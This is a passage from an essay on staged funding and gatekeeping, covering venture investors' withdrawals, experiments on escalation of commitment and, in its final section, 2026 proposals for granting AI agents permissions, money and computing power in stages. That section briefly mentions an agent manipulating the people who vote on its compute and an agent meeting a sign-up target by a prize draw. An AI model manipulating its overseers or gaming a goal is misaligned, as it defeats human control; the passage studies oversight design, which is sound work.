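The investor may still be at fault, because the middling companies use up money and attention, and a good investor might have dropped many of them by the third round. But falling rates alone don't prove that investors become more reluctant to stop. Controlling for a company's age, sales or patents helps only as far as those measures reflect its quality. Guler's interviews are valuable partly because they don't depend on this comparison, and they describe pressures that could produce the same pattern.

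Li and Chi (2012), in *Venture Capitalists' Decision to Withdraw*, found contrary evidence in a larger American sample of 14,323 companies that received their first venture money between 1980 and 2001. Investors were more likely to withdraw the more rounds they had funded. They were also more likely to withdraw when there were more co-investors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that co-investors keep each other from leaving. Investors with older funds were more likely to withdraw too, although Guler suspected that a fund's limited life encouraged overinvestment.

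It is not clear why the results differ. Li and Chi controlled for the total amount an investor had already put in, and investors were less likely to leave companies that had received more of their money. Their estimate for an extra round therefore measures the effect of spreading the same total over more payments. An investor that does this may have had doubts from the start. Li and Chi also assumed that an investor had left after only 549 days without a new round. The number of rounds was a background variable in their study, whereas Guler set out to examine it. Earlier researchers also disagreed about whether venture capitalists are more likely to fund a company for the first time or to fund it again (Khanin, 2006).

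Venture investors do not approve everything, according to Li and Chi's figures. Of 52,891 pairings between an investor and a company, 28,230, or about 53%, ended in withdrawal. More than 87% of the venture firms had withdrawn at least once. Counted by decision rather than by pairing, an investor withdrew in about 20% of the rounds.

McGrath suggests that companies are probably far worse than venture capitalists at stopping failing projects, because they have more internal pressure to continue. The evidence on drugs doesn't obviously support that. Drug companies ended projects at about 31% of decisions, although the comparison is loose because a venture-backed company can survive one investor's withdrawal. Neither the drug figure nor the venture figure measures the share of failing projects or companies that were stopped.

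A venture round seems to be a real gate, since investors often stop funding companies at one. It is less certain that they stop funding the right companies, or that their judgment stays sound after they have funded a company several times.

### Good reasons to keep paying

It can be sensible to keep funding a company even when its prospects look poor. Suppose it costs $1 million to keep a company alive for a year, after which finishing its product will cost $5 million. If the industry is stable, the finished business will be worth $5.5 million. The investor would be spending $1 million now to gain only $500,000 next year, so it should stop.

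In a volatile industry, the business is equally likely to be worth $1 million or $10 million. The average is still $5.5 million, but the investor can wait and pay the $5 million only if the business turns out to be worth $10 million. This 50% chance of gaining $5 million is worth $2.5 million, so the investor should spend the $1 million to get it.

Li and Chi found behaviour consistent with this. When uncertainty in an industry rose from the median to the 80th percentile, investors' rate of withdrawal was about 11% lower. Devigne and colleagues reply that waiting is worth less to a venture capitalist than this theory suggests, because funds have a limited life and partners can look after only a limited number of companies. In the calculation, the volatile company is also better than the stable one only if the investor would stop after the bad outcome instead of paying the $5 million regardless.

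Investors also have a reason to continue that has little to do with the company, because withdrawing can hurt their reputation. Pavel Zhelyazkov and Ranjay Gulati studied what happened to US venture firms that withdrew from joint investments between 1985 and 2008. According to a summary by HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university, firms were less likely to invest again with partners who had abandoned them. Firms that frequently withdrew were less attractive to investors generally. Firms connected to the abandoned partners also tended to avoid those that had withdrawn, presumably because they had heard about the withdrawals.

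An investor might therefore fund a weak company again to keep its partners. Suppose it expects to lose $300,000 on another payment, but refusing would create a 40% chance of losing a place in a future deal worth $1 million to it. Refusing would then cost $400,000 on average, so paying is the better choice.

The venture investor Fred Wilson writes in AVC's *Sunk Costs* that his firm had followed every one of its seed investments, the small sums it puts into very young companies, with another round. Most of these follow-ons were good, but a few were marginal or bad. The firm knowingly made those few, largely for its reputation, and kept them small. Wilson is much more critical of investments meant to protect money already invested, and says that most of them turned out to be marginal or bad.

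Wilson's policy may well have been profitable, but the gate after the seed round had a catch rate of zero. An outsider who saw a second payment could not tell whether the firm believed in the company or was protecting its own reputation. The size of the payment might indicate the motive. An investor protecting its reputation should give as little as it can without causing offence, whereas an overcommitted one may give whatever the company needs.

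The current fund's backers pay for a follow-on investment made for the sake of reputation, but the better deals it attracts may go to a later fund with different backers. Continuing to fund a company can therefore be rational for the investor making the decision but bad for the principal, in this case the current fund's backers.

### Refusals and closed markets

An investor can also leave a company that is doing reasonably well. AVC's *Broken Syndicates* explains that some investors manage such large funds that they need exits worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and they leave when a company can't provide one. Others have funds too small to keep investing round after round. Sometimes the partner who championed the company leaves the firm. *It's Not You, It's Me*, a study of venture investing by corporations, considers whether a corporation might also leave because its own technology has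 changed.

An investor's other holdings also matter. Li and Chi found that venture firms with more investments concentrated in an industry were slightly more likely to withdraw from any one of them. An investor with five companies working on drug delivery can drop one and still benefit if the field does well.

All of this makes it risky to treat a withdrawal as investors' judgment of the company, and a shortage of money makes it riskier. Suppose 100 companies seek a new round, 60 failing and 40 sound. In a normal year, investors refuse 30 of the failing companies and 4 of the sound ones, and fund the other 66. In a bad year, they make the same judgments but have only enough money for half of those 66, chosen roughly at random.

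| | Normal year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that raise a round | 66 | 33 |
| Share of failing companies that get no money | 50% | 75% |
| Share of sound companies that get no money | 10% | 55% |

Investors recognised no more failures than before, and most of the sound companies went unfunded. Looking only at the failing companies would make investors seem to have become much stricter. The share of companies that fail to raise a next round is therefore a poor measure of how well investors judge them, especially when it changes sharply from one year to the next.

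One useful check is to look at companies that one investor stopped funding while another continued. These companies could still raise money, so the investor who left either disliked their prospects or had its own reasons for leaving. But this method leaves out companies that every investor abandoned, which probably include the clearest failures.

In the European sample, terminations were more common when more venture-backed companies were going public. This may be because investors drop weak companies when they have better alternatives, but it may also reflect when departures are recorded. If an investor leaves a company that later raises more money, the departure appears in the data only when that next round takes place. New rounds are easier to raise in good markets, so more departures would appear then even if investors had decided to leave long before.

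Tranches could provide a cleaner test, because the contract states the condition for each payment. A researcher would need to count the missed milestones and check how often investors then refused to pay. The original contracts don't show this, since investors make those decisions after signing them.

Even then, paying a company that missed a milestone isn't always a mistake, because the company may still be worth funding. The researcher would also need to know each company's prospects on the day the investor decided.

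## Choosing reviewers and rules that can say no

Researchers who study real investments seldom know whether stopping would have been the right decision. In an experiment, they can design the case so that stopping is right. Participants read about an invented project that is going badly and decide whether to keep funding it. Everyone sees the same figures, so researchers can change one other detail, such as who approved the project, and see whether more people continue.

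Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing to invest in a failing course of action because of earlier involvement in it. Experiments suggest that involvement is only one of several reasons people continue, so replacing the person who approved a project won't help if the new reviewer is likely to continue it for other reasons.

### Why people continue failing projects

In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between a company's two divisions. Some chose which division would get the first $10 million, and others were told that someone else had chosen. They then learned how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. If the division had done badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13 million, while students who had not picked it gave it a little over $9 million.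 Staw's explanation was that people spend more to justify their first choice.

Only some attempts to reproduce this result succeeded. In the mid-1980s, Singer and Singer repeated the part of the experiment in which participants were responsible for a failing division, and their 96 participants gave it only 46% of the money on average. Staw's students also had no figures showing what another million would earn in either division. Giving more to the failing division wasn't necessarily a mistake, since it may have been the one that most needed money.

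People are also more likely to continue a failing project when the product is new and exciting. Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, asked managers to make a go/kill decision at each stage of an invented project. The forecasts were equally poor for a highly innovative product and for a small improvement, but managers were more willing to continue the innovative one.

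*Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996), a dissertation that Calantone supervised, describes an experiment of this kind with 285 business people from executive MBA programmes. Each reviewed a failing project three times. They were generally more willing to continue if they were responsible for starting the project or if the product was innovative. Their commitment generally fell from one review to the next as the bad forecasts accumulated, but the effects of responsibility and novelty did not fade. Schmidt also varied the credibility of the information's source, which made no difference. A principal may therefore gain little by hiring a more reputable analyst to deliver the same bad news.

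Giving innovative products more leeway when their forecasts are bad may make some sense, because those forecasts are partly guesswork, while forecasts for familiar products draw on past sales. But good forecasts for innovative products are also partly guesswork, so gatekeepers who discount only the bad ones will approve too many of these products.

A third cause is that the project is nearly finished. If a firm has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget, the project is probably also about 90% complete, so it is hard to tell whether managers continue because of the money already spent or because they have almost finished. Conlon and Garland ran experiments that separated the two. As Boehne and Paese (2000) summarise them, completion substantially affected willingness to continue in every experiment, while the money already spent had virtually no effect. Garland and Conlon suggested that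 as work advances, finishing the project takes priority over making a profit from it.

A project may be worth finishing because its remaining costs are low, but not merely because it is mostly complete. Suppose one project is 90% complete and another is 10% complete, but each needs another $1 million and will be worth $600,000 when finished. The firm should stop both, and a reviewer who would continue only the first is wrongly counting its 90% completion in its favor.

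A new reviewer might make the same mistake. Liang (2021) notes in *The goal is attainable* that Conlon and Garland found the completion effect whether or not people were responsible for the project. A simpler precaution is to leave the percentage complete out of the gate papers and show only the remaining cost and the expected value. That would suit AI agents too, since a reviewer can't tell from "95% complete" in an agent's report what the last 5% will cost.

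### How early optimism survives bad news

People who are responsible for a project also tend to believe in it, so either responsibility or belief could explain why they continue. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. About two-thirds of the 142 participants were MBA students, and the rest were mid-level managers in an executive MBA programme. The participants read about a company deciding whether to spend $2.5 million on machinery for an improved truck valve. An analyst's report predicted a profit.

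Some participants decided for themselves whether to launch the valve. They knew that a success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who chose to launch became the valve's brand manager. Others gave anonymous opinions about the valve's prospects, and their boss made the decision. In the scenario, this second group then worked on something else for two years and came back to help reassess the valve.

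By that time, the valve's market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could fix. The expected value of continuing was much lower than the guaranteed amount the company would get by withdrawing the valve and selling the equipment. Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded 12 participants who had declined to launch or whose own forecasts implied they would have declined. Of the other 130, 68 (52%) chose to continue. The catch rate was therefore 48%, about what the riskier version of the $10 million project needs to break even.

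The participants' beliefs at the second decision predicted their choices well, and those beliefs were too close to their original ones. Biyalogorsky and colleagues found signs of this in three places:

- **Ratings.** People who had been more optimistic about the valve overall gave higher ratings to its actual market share and market growth, even after allowing for the new information and for what they had expected of each.
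- **Weights.** The analyst had said that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's financial success, competitors' response for 22% and market growth for 8%. Nothing in the new information changed that. But participants gave less importance to whatever had disappointed them and more to whatever had gone well. When someone's rating of a factor fell by one point on a nine-point scale, its weight fell by about 2 points out of 100.
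- **Overall judgment.** When people combined everything into one opinion, they used their original opinion again, although it had already influenced the ratings.

Counting the original opinion twice can change the decision. Suppose a manager first gave the valve 80 points out of 100, and the new evidence on its own would justify 30. If both deserve equal weight, the new score should be 55, which is below a pass mark of 60. But if the manager then averages that 55 with the original 80, the valve scores 67.5 and passes. Something similar may have happened at Sony Ericsson, where projects went ahead on old sales forecasts.

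A scorecard can prevent some of this if the firm fixes the weights before the results arrive. Gatekeepers could still rate a poor market share too generously, but they could no longer decide that market share had become less important.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that biased beliefs, rather than responsibility, drive escalation. Their evidence that beliefs matter is stronger than their evidence that responsibility doesn't. People who had made the launch decision had about 2.3 times higher odds of continuing than people who hadn't, and accounting for beliefs reduced this only to about 2.2. The estimate was no longer statistically significant, but because it barely shrank, the experiment doesn't rule out a direct effect of responsibility. It does show that people can continue a failing project they didn't approve.

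Even the less involved participants had studied the valve and given an opinion before the launch, though many companies would probably consider someone like that independent. The head of fundraising who said two months ago that the charity's newsletter plan looked promising may not be the best person to review it now, even if the director alone approved it.

### Five decision aids for executives

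Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran the most direct test of remedies in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. They gave senior executives a launch that had failed and asked whether to stop it. They found a strong bias towards continuing, then tested five decision aids.

To check that stopping was the right answer, they gave the financial information for the second decision to 20 academic experts, all of whom stopped the product. But Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that between 45% and 100% of the executives continued, depending on the condition. Even in the control condition, 14 of 41 managers (34%) continued. When Biyalogorsky and colleagues repeated that condition with 20 of their own participants, 8 continued.

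A gate's value depends heavily on these rates. The table applies them to the riskier version of the $10 million project, still assuming that the gate passes 90% of good projects.

| Share who continue a failing project | Catch rate | Average value of the $10 million project |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (control condition) | 66% | gain of $1.2 million |
| 45% (lowest rate among the other conditions) | 55% | gain of $0.5 million |
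| 100% (highest rate) | 0% | loss of $3.0 million |

Better information did not reduce the bias much, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes to fix gates with better reports. The result makes sense if people interpret new information in light of what they already believe. The executives presumably understood the figures but struggled to change their minds in response.

Asking executives to choose their own stopping rule at launch didn't help much either, and some ignored their rule when the time came. Biyalogorsky and colleagues compare this with research on information technology projects by Keil, Mann and Rai, who found that the best explanation for escalation was the tendency to replace the goal of making money with that of finishing.

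The two most effective aids were a stopping rule that executives committed to at launch and a new decision maker for the stopping decision. The new decision maker did marginally better. But no aid brought commitment down to the level of the control condition, and about a third of the managers in that condition continued too. Part of the problem was therefore ordinary misjudgment, which a remedy for escalation can't be expected to fix.

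It isn't obvious why a predetermined rule should work better than a self-chosen one. People may set lenient rules for themselves, or they may feel entitled to change a rule they wrote, whereas changing someone else's means explaining themselves. In a related pair of experiments with 208 participants, Lee and colleagues found that people escalated most for goals they had set themselves, less for goals assigned to them and least for goals they had inherited. Differences in responsibility didn't explain the pattern.

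If the same is true of stopping rules, the project's manager should not write them or be able to waive them. The manager can still suggest what to measure.

### When a stopping rule becomes a target

Even a rule set in advance can make matters worse if the project narrowly misses it. Liang adapted the valve case for 128 MBA students with an average of 8.6 years' work experience. In some versions, the company required a market share of at least 25%, and in the others it set no minimum. Some students had launched and managed the valve, while others were reviewing someone else's decision.

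The valve had a market share of 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two. The second figure was below the 25% minimum, so the rule clearly required stopping. But Liang found that students with the rule were more likely to continue than those without it. They also considered the result less bad and thought the product was more likely to reach its goal. On a nine-point scale, students who had not launched the valve rated how attainable the goal was at an average of 5.57 with the rule and 4.53 without it.

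Liang argues that people came to treat meeting the rule as a smaller goal in its own right. They stopped thinking about whether the valve would make enough money and concentrated on the missing 1.25 percentage points, which seemed easy to recover. But the share was falling, so the product was getting further from the target.

This was partly rational. Without a stated minimum, students had little idea how bad 23.75% was. Once the company told them 25% would be acceptable, they had some reason to think 23.75% was not a disaster. Their mistake was to use the minimum to judge how the valve was doing while disregarding the instruction that came with it.

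Changing the reviewer did not solve the problem. Without a stopping rule, students who were new to the decision were more likely to stop than those who had launched the valve. With the rule and a near miss, the new reviewers also became more likely to continue. The experiment tested only a near miss, and a share of 12% would probably have looked like a failure to everyone, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that predetermined rules generally help.

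Near misses are common, partly because teams work towards the threshold. If the charity requires 60 of its 200 trial subscribers to be reading after a month and 57 are, a reviewer will be tempted to give the agent another two weeks. The charity could decide beforehand that anything below 60 ends the trial and that the agent needs a new proposal to try again. This rule would sometimes end a decent newsletter because of bad luck, since 57 and 60 are practically the same result. If that risk seems too high, the charity can set a lower threshold or test the newsletter on more subscribers from the start.

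### What makes a reviewer new

Evidence from real organisations also gives qualified support for changing the decision maker. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley studied a bank's commercial loans and, according to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, found that changing the decision maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. A separate test in a working organisation gave conditional support to having different people make the first decision and the next.

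Replacing the decision maker has drawbacks. The new person knows less about the work and may need weeks to learn what the old one could have explained in an hour. The rule can also discourage honest reporting. If a bank's loan officer loses an account whenever she reports that the borrower is in trouble, she has a reason to describe the trouble as temporary. Project leaders required to raise Cooper's red flags would have a similar reason to play down problems if they were replaced each time they raised one.

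Replacing the decision maker may not be necessary if the first decision was explicitly provisional. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, question the usual advice to do so for real options, which are investments that buy the right to decide later. They call their results counterintuitive because earlier experiments often found that involvement in the first decision makes people stick with a losing course.

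Options might be different because stopping is easier to defend when the original decision was to run a test. Suppose one manager approves a $10 million product and another approves $1 million to find out whether the product is worth making. If the evidence is bad, the first manager has to cancel a product she endorsed, while the second can say that the test worked and saved the company $9 million.

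Staged funding should in principle let every manager approve one stage at a time. In many companies it probably doesn't, because people treat the first approval as approval of the whole product. A principal can check which it has approved by looking at what it has announced. If it has already promised customers a launch date, it has approved the whole product.

Considering a project's future options can also make continuing it look better than it is. Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006) examined whether managers who continue troubled software projects are sometimes responding rationally to the options those projects contain. For example, a late inventory system might give a retailer the chance to open an online shop next year. That can be a good reason to finish it, but a manager who wants to continue can usually think of a future use for the work. A reviewer should ask what the option would cost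 to use and who has agreed to pay for it.

Adding an outside adviser is a less drastic change than replacing the decision maker. In an experiment, 137 research and development managers had to decide in a stage-gate setting whether to abandon an earlier choice that would probably lose more and more money. Visual decision aids and advice from a consultant both made them less likely to continue.

Although better information hardly helped executives, a visual aid may work differently because it can make the relevant comparison hard for the manager to overlook. For example, a chart can show the expected value of continuing beside the proceeds of stopping, using only figures already in the report. A consultant offers a conclusion that the manager would have to reject openly.

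Advice can also make decisions worse. Kier and colleagues found that recommendations from the team increased entrepreneurs' persistence with losing projects. The adviser therefore needs some distance from the team as well as knowledge of the work. Group discussion may not provide that distance. In a simulation with 66 teams, Huang and colleagues found that shared hope increased escalation more than shared fear reduced it.

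### How a reviewer's past mistakes matter

Even a reviewer who is new to a project has experience of other projects. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) studied how an earlier mistake affects the next decision, using two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers. They compared commission errors (continuing a project that then fails) with omission errors (dropping a project that would have succeeded).

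The proposed explanation is regret. Someone who has kept a bad project (a commission error) expects to regret keeping another, while someone who has dropped a good one (an omission error) expects to regret dropping another. For example, a manager who cancelled a phone app and then watched a competitor succeed with a similar one may find it hard to cancel the next app, even if it has no customers.

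The effects depended on the manager's temperament. Commission errors reduced escalation through this kind of regret among managers who were not strongly focused on duties and avoiding losses. Perhaps more cautious managers already worried about losses and had less to learn from suffering one. Omission errors increased escalation among managers who were strongly focused on ideals and gains.

Past success can also distort decisions. Nickel and colleagues cite an experiment by Bragger and colleagues with 136 participants, in which people who had succeeded earlier took longer to leave a failing venture, particularly when the feedback was ambiguous. A record of picking winners therefore does not by itself make someone a good gate reviewer.

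Choosing reviewers by personality or old regrets would be difficult and perhaps unfair. A principal has more influence over which mistakes reviewers hear about. Firms seldom learn that a project they stopped would have succeeded, but when they do, the example is vivid because it usually involves a competitor making money from the same idea. If colleagues retell one missed success for ten years and never mention the forty sensible cancellations, reviewers will probably become too lenient. A list of stopped projects, with the money each saved and any later evidence about the idea, would give them a more balanced picture.

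### Paying for bad news

*Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* (Simester and Zhang, 2010) explains how a firm can continue weak products without anyone making the error of judgment that the earlier explanations assume. In the model, a firm wants its product managers to work hard and to admit when a product has poor prospects. Rewarding success encourages hard work, but it also encourages managers to continue weak products in the hope of getting lucky. To stop weak products, the firm has to reward managers for killing them too, which makes success less valuable by comparison.

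An invented example, simpler than the model itself, shows how this can make weak products worth tolerating. A manager can work hard or take it easy, and the firm can't see which. Working hard costs her the equivalent of $30,000 in lost evenings and weekends. Demand turns out to be strong half the time and weak half the time, and only she learns which before the launch. Her work affects the chance of success in both cases:

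| | She works hard | She takes it easy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 80% | 50% |
| Weak demand | 30% | 0% |

Suppose the firm launches everything and pays a bonus for each success. Hard work raises the chance of a bonus by 30 percentage points whatever the demand, so a $100,000 bonus is just enough to make that work worth $30,000 to her. Across both kinds of demand, the product succeeds 55% of the time, so the firm pays an average bonus of $55,000.

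Now suppose the firm wants her to cancel the product when demand is weak. If she has worked hard, cancelling means giving up a 30% chance of the bonus, so the firm has to offer her at least 30% of the bonus to cancel. But she would also get that payment if she hadn't worked hard. Her hard work now affects her pay only when demand is strong, which is half the time, so it raises her chance of a bonus by only 15 percentage points. The success bonus has to double to $200,000, and the payment for cancelling has to be $60,000. On average, the firm pays $110,000, twice as much as before.

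Honest cancellations therefore cost the firm an extra $55,000. If launching a product with weak demand loses $80,000 on average before bonuses, cancelling saves that amount half the time, or $40,000 on average, so the firm does better by keeping the cheaper contract and letting weak products go to market. If such a launch loses $200,000, cancelling saves $100,000 on average, and the more expensive contract is worth it.

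Everyone in the example knows that some products are weak, but the first firm has decided that finding out which ones would cost too much. An observer who saw only the launches would mistakenly think that its managers couldn't bring themselves to cancel a product.

This explanation doesn't account for all the experimental evidence. Many participants in the valve study who had not made the launch decision still chose to continue, even though success would not have earned them a promotion. They also updated their beliefs too little, which a model of well-informed managers doesn't predict. Each explanation is probably right about some firms, and they call for different remedies. A new reviewer can correct for the old manager's optimism, but if only the old manager knows how weak demand is, the new reviewer may approve the product for lack of that information.

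The firm would have to pay the manager less for bad news if it had another way to learn it. If it can test demand independently, it doesn't need to pay the manager to report the result. The charity is in the same position if it checks for itself how many subscribers are still reading.

Praise may also be a cheaper way than a bonus to reward a team for stopping. A former chief executive of Eastman Kodak told a class of executives that he counted a team as a success when it rightly stopped investing in its own idea, and he called one such project "the world's fastest failure". Such praise can make stopping less embarrassing, but it probably can't outweigh a $200,000 bonus for launching.

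### The tested remedies compared

Almost all the evidence for these remedies comes from projects that participants should have stopped. Someone who refused everything would have got a perfect score, so the experiments don't show how many good projects a stricter reviewer would also stop. If a remedy raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points, a rise in false stops of about 26 points would cancel the gain in the riskier version of the $10 million project. In the version with a 60% chance of being good, a rise of 7.5 points would cancel it. A firm that tries one of these remedies should therefore include some good projects in its test.

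Most participants also decided about an invented company, alone and in a single sitting. They had no colleagues to disappoint and nothing of their own to lose, so real reviewers may find it harder to stop a project.

| Remedy | Tested on | Effect on failing projects | What it left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Senior executives (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin) | Little reduction in the bias | People still interpreted the news in the light of their earlier optimism |
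| More credible source of information | 285 business people (Schmidt) | None | Responsibility and novelty still increased commitment |
| Stopping rule chosen by the decision maker | Senior executives (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin) | Little reduction in the bias | Some people ignored their own rule |
| Predetermined stopping rule | Senior executives (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin); 128 MBA students (Liang) | One of the two best aids for the executives; made the students more likely to continue after a near miss | Commitment stayed above the control condition; a narrow miss looked like progress |
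| New decision maker | Senior executives (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin); 128 MBA students (Liang); a bank's commercial lending | Marginally the best aid for the executives; helped the students when there was no stopping rule; reduced escalation at the bank | Commitment stayed above the control condition; new reviewers were also swayed by a near miss |
| Visual decision aids and a consultant's advice | 137 research and development managers | Fewer decisions to continue | The original manager still made the decision |
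| Payment for cancelling weak products | Nobody; a mathematical model (Simester and Zhang) | Managers reveal weak demand if the payment is high enough | Weak products continue when honesty costs more than it saves |

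## Granting authority to AI agents in stages

Besides money, a principal can grant an AI agent permissions, computing power or freedom from supervision. In 2026, researchers proposed ways to control each of these. Some would let an agent gain authority over time, while others set limits that stay the same until someone rewrites them.

### Permissions and levels of autonomy

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. In their scheme, an agent's permissions cover one task and the delegator can revoke them. How much control a task needs depends partly on whether its effects can be undone and how easily someone can check the result. Sending emails therefore needs tighter limits than drafting them. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but open-ended research requires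 either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Most mandates that last for weeks are probably more like research.

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that software teams write down an agent's authority before they build it. The team first has to justify using an agent instead of something simpler and state what improvement would make the extra complexity worthwhile. In one example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges has to reduce current delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A proposed agent for reviewing code fails this test because its task is largely predictable and the expected gain is small.

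If the agent passes, the team sorts its actions into three tiers. The discharge agent may read a patient's chart without asking. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign a discharge order. The team also writes stop conditions. For example, the agent must hand back control if nobody supplies missing chart data within two hours.

These tiers depend on the type of action, so an agent that has worked perfectly for a year has no more authority than it had on its first day. The only gate after launch comes when the team upgrades the underlying model and must test the limits again. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on real systems.

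Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) come closer to staged authority in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Their framework rates what an agent can do separately from what it may do, with five levels for each. Reviewers start with the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy they could allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they move down one level at a time until it is acceptable. At the third level of autonomy, the agent carries out work under supervision, and people can approve or reverse its actions. At the fourth, people set the goal and the limits but no longer approve individual steps. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at the third level or below.

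The separation is useful at a gate because a successful stage is mostly evidence of capability. Suppose the charity's newsletter agent writes three good issues, and a member of staff checks and sends each one. These issues are evidence that the agent can write a newsletter, but they don't show how much harm a single bad issue would do. The charity should also consider that harm before letting the agent send an issue to 40,000 people unchecked.

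Someone also has to decide when to hold reviews. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent pauses when it judges that it shouldn't continue alone. Tomašev and colleagues argue that highly uncertain work needs escalation rather than predetermined checkpoints. Escalation saves reviewers a lot of time, but it depends on the agent recognising trouble, much as Cooper's red flags depend on project leaders reporting trouble. The agent that ran the prize draw would have seen no reason to pause, because its sign-ups were excellent. A long mandate therefore needs at least some fixed gates.

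### Fees and working capital on separate tracks

The proposal closest to tranche payment is the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating users when something goes wrong. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, keep the agent's fee apart from the money that the agent needs to do the job. They illustrate it with a user called Andy, who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

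1. **Agreement.** Andy's software assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the agent asks for $2, and they settle on $2. Both sides sign a document that fixes the task, the deadline and how someone will judge success.
2. **Fee.** The $2 goes into escrow, which means that a third party holds it until the agreed conditions are met.
3. **Insurance.** The agent requests the $10. An underwriter, who would compensate Andy for a loss, estimates the risk. It asks Andy for a premium of $0.20 and the agent's side for a $1 deposit as collateral.
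4. **Release.** If both pay and Andy's side approves, the agent receives the $10. If the underwriter declines the job or either side refuses its terms, the job ends unless Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk.
5. **Evidence.** The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt.
6. **Settlement.** An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the agent's side receives the $2 fee and gets its deposit back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss from the underwriter, up to a limit. The agent's side may lose its deposit.

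Nobody would pay $2.20 to exchange $10, but the same steps could apply to much larger sums.

The fee resembles a tranche because both sides agree on the condition in advance and someone checks that it has been met before any money moves. Unlike a tranche, which funds the next stage, the fee pays for work already done. The working capital does fund future work, but the agent receives it before there is any result to examine, based on the underwriter's estimate of the risk. Nobody reviews the job halfway through. A principal who wanted to use this scheme for a three-month mandate would have to divide the work into several jobs and sign a new agreement for each.

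The underwriter is in some ways a better gatekeeper than a manager because, like a new investor in a venture round, it loses its own money if it approves a bad job. But the underwriter judges only whether the agent will do what the agreement requires, while the investor judges whether the company is worth funding. If the charity had signed an agreement to triple its newsletter sign-ups, for example, the evaluator would have approved the prize draw and the underwriter would have owed nothing.

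To set the premium, Hua and colleagues multiply the estimated chance of failure by the money that the deposit doesn't cover, then add a margin:

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Here *p* is the chance of failure, *M* is the working capital, *D* is the deposit and *λ* is the margin. Suppose a job needs $1,000, has a 15% chance of failing and comes with a $500 deposit. The underwriter could lose $500, so its expected loss is $75. With a margin of 20%, it charges $90.

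Hua and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium included no margin, users insured 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. When the premium was twice as high, users insured only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

In another run, the underwriter recognised no risk, so it charged nothing. The share of jobs with insurance rose to 82%, and the underwriter lost the equivalent of about 600 average jobs. Users may therefore like a gatekeeper because it judges risk poorly.

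The deposits also prevented about 15–20% of failures in the runs that varied the margin, but they did this by stopping some jobs from going ahead. Hua and colleagues assume that when the underwriter demands a deposit equal to the full working capital, 90% of providers refuse and half of their users then give up, so 45% of those jobs never happen. Jobs rarely fail in the simulation, so most of the cancelled ones would have succeeded, but none of its four measures counts these false stops. The failure rates weren't fitted to real data, so the results illustrate the trade-offs and don't predict how well the scheme would work.

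### Computing power for one period at a time

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving an AI agent computing power one period at a time, much as investors fund a company round by round. In each period, the people the agent affects spend a special currency to support or oppose it, and the result determines whether it can run for another period.

The support on each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five supporters contribute 4 units each, their total support is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100. One opponent who contributes 36 units has a total of 36. The opponent contributed more than the supporters' combined 20 units, but the agent still wins by 64 because more people back it. The agent receives computing power in proportion to its lead, or by another formula that increases with the lead, up to a safety limit that no amount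 of support can raise.

Chandra and colleagues suggest enforcing the decision with chips that need a signed licence to run, which would state a budget and an expiry date. This passes the test from the first section because the agent stops if nobody makes a decision. Researchers have built prototypes of such chips, but the full scheme is still a mathematical model.

An agent needs a larger lead to start than to continue, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off when opinion is nearly balanced. This rule looks unwise because evidence on human gatekeepers shows that they already tend to favour existing projects, and the rule would favour them further. For example, if an agent needed a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue, one whose lead had fallen from 64 to 30 would keep running, although a new agent with a lead of 30 could not start.

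The scheme isn't meant for agents that could do irreversible harm, because a vote at the end of the period would come too late. Chandra and colleagues also say the main unsolved problem is how to prevent an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

None of these proposals seems to draw on stage-gate reviews or venture rounds, though they resemble both. The table shows what each proposal releases and where its main idea comes from.

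| Proposal | What the agent receives | How it gets more | Main source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Permissions for one task | The delegator grants new ones | Research on human organisations |
| Arora and colleagues | Authority for some types of action | The team rewrites the policy | Methods for specifying software |
| Zheng and colleagues | One of five levels of autonomy | Reviewers accept the risk of a higher level | The way companies limit employees' authority |
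| Hua and colleagues | Working capital, then a fee for success | Both sides agree on another job | Escrow, insurance and performance bonds |
| Chandra and colleagues | Computing power for one period | Enough people support another period | Crowdfunding with a minimum target |

### Gates on whole models

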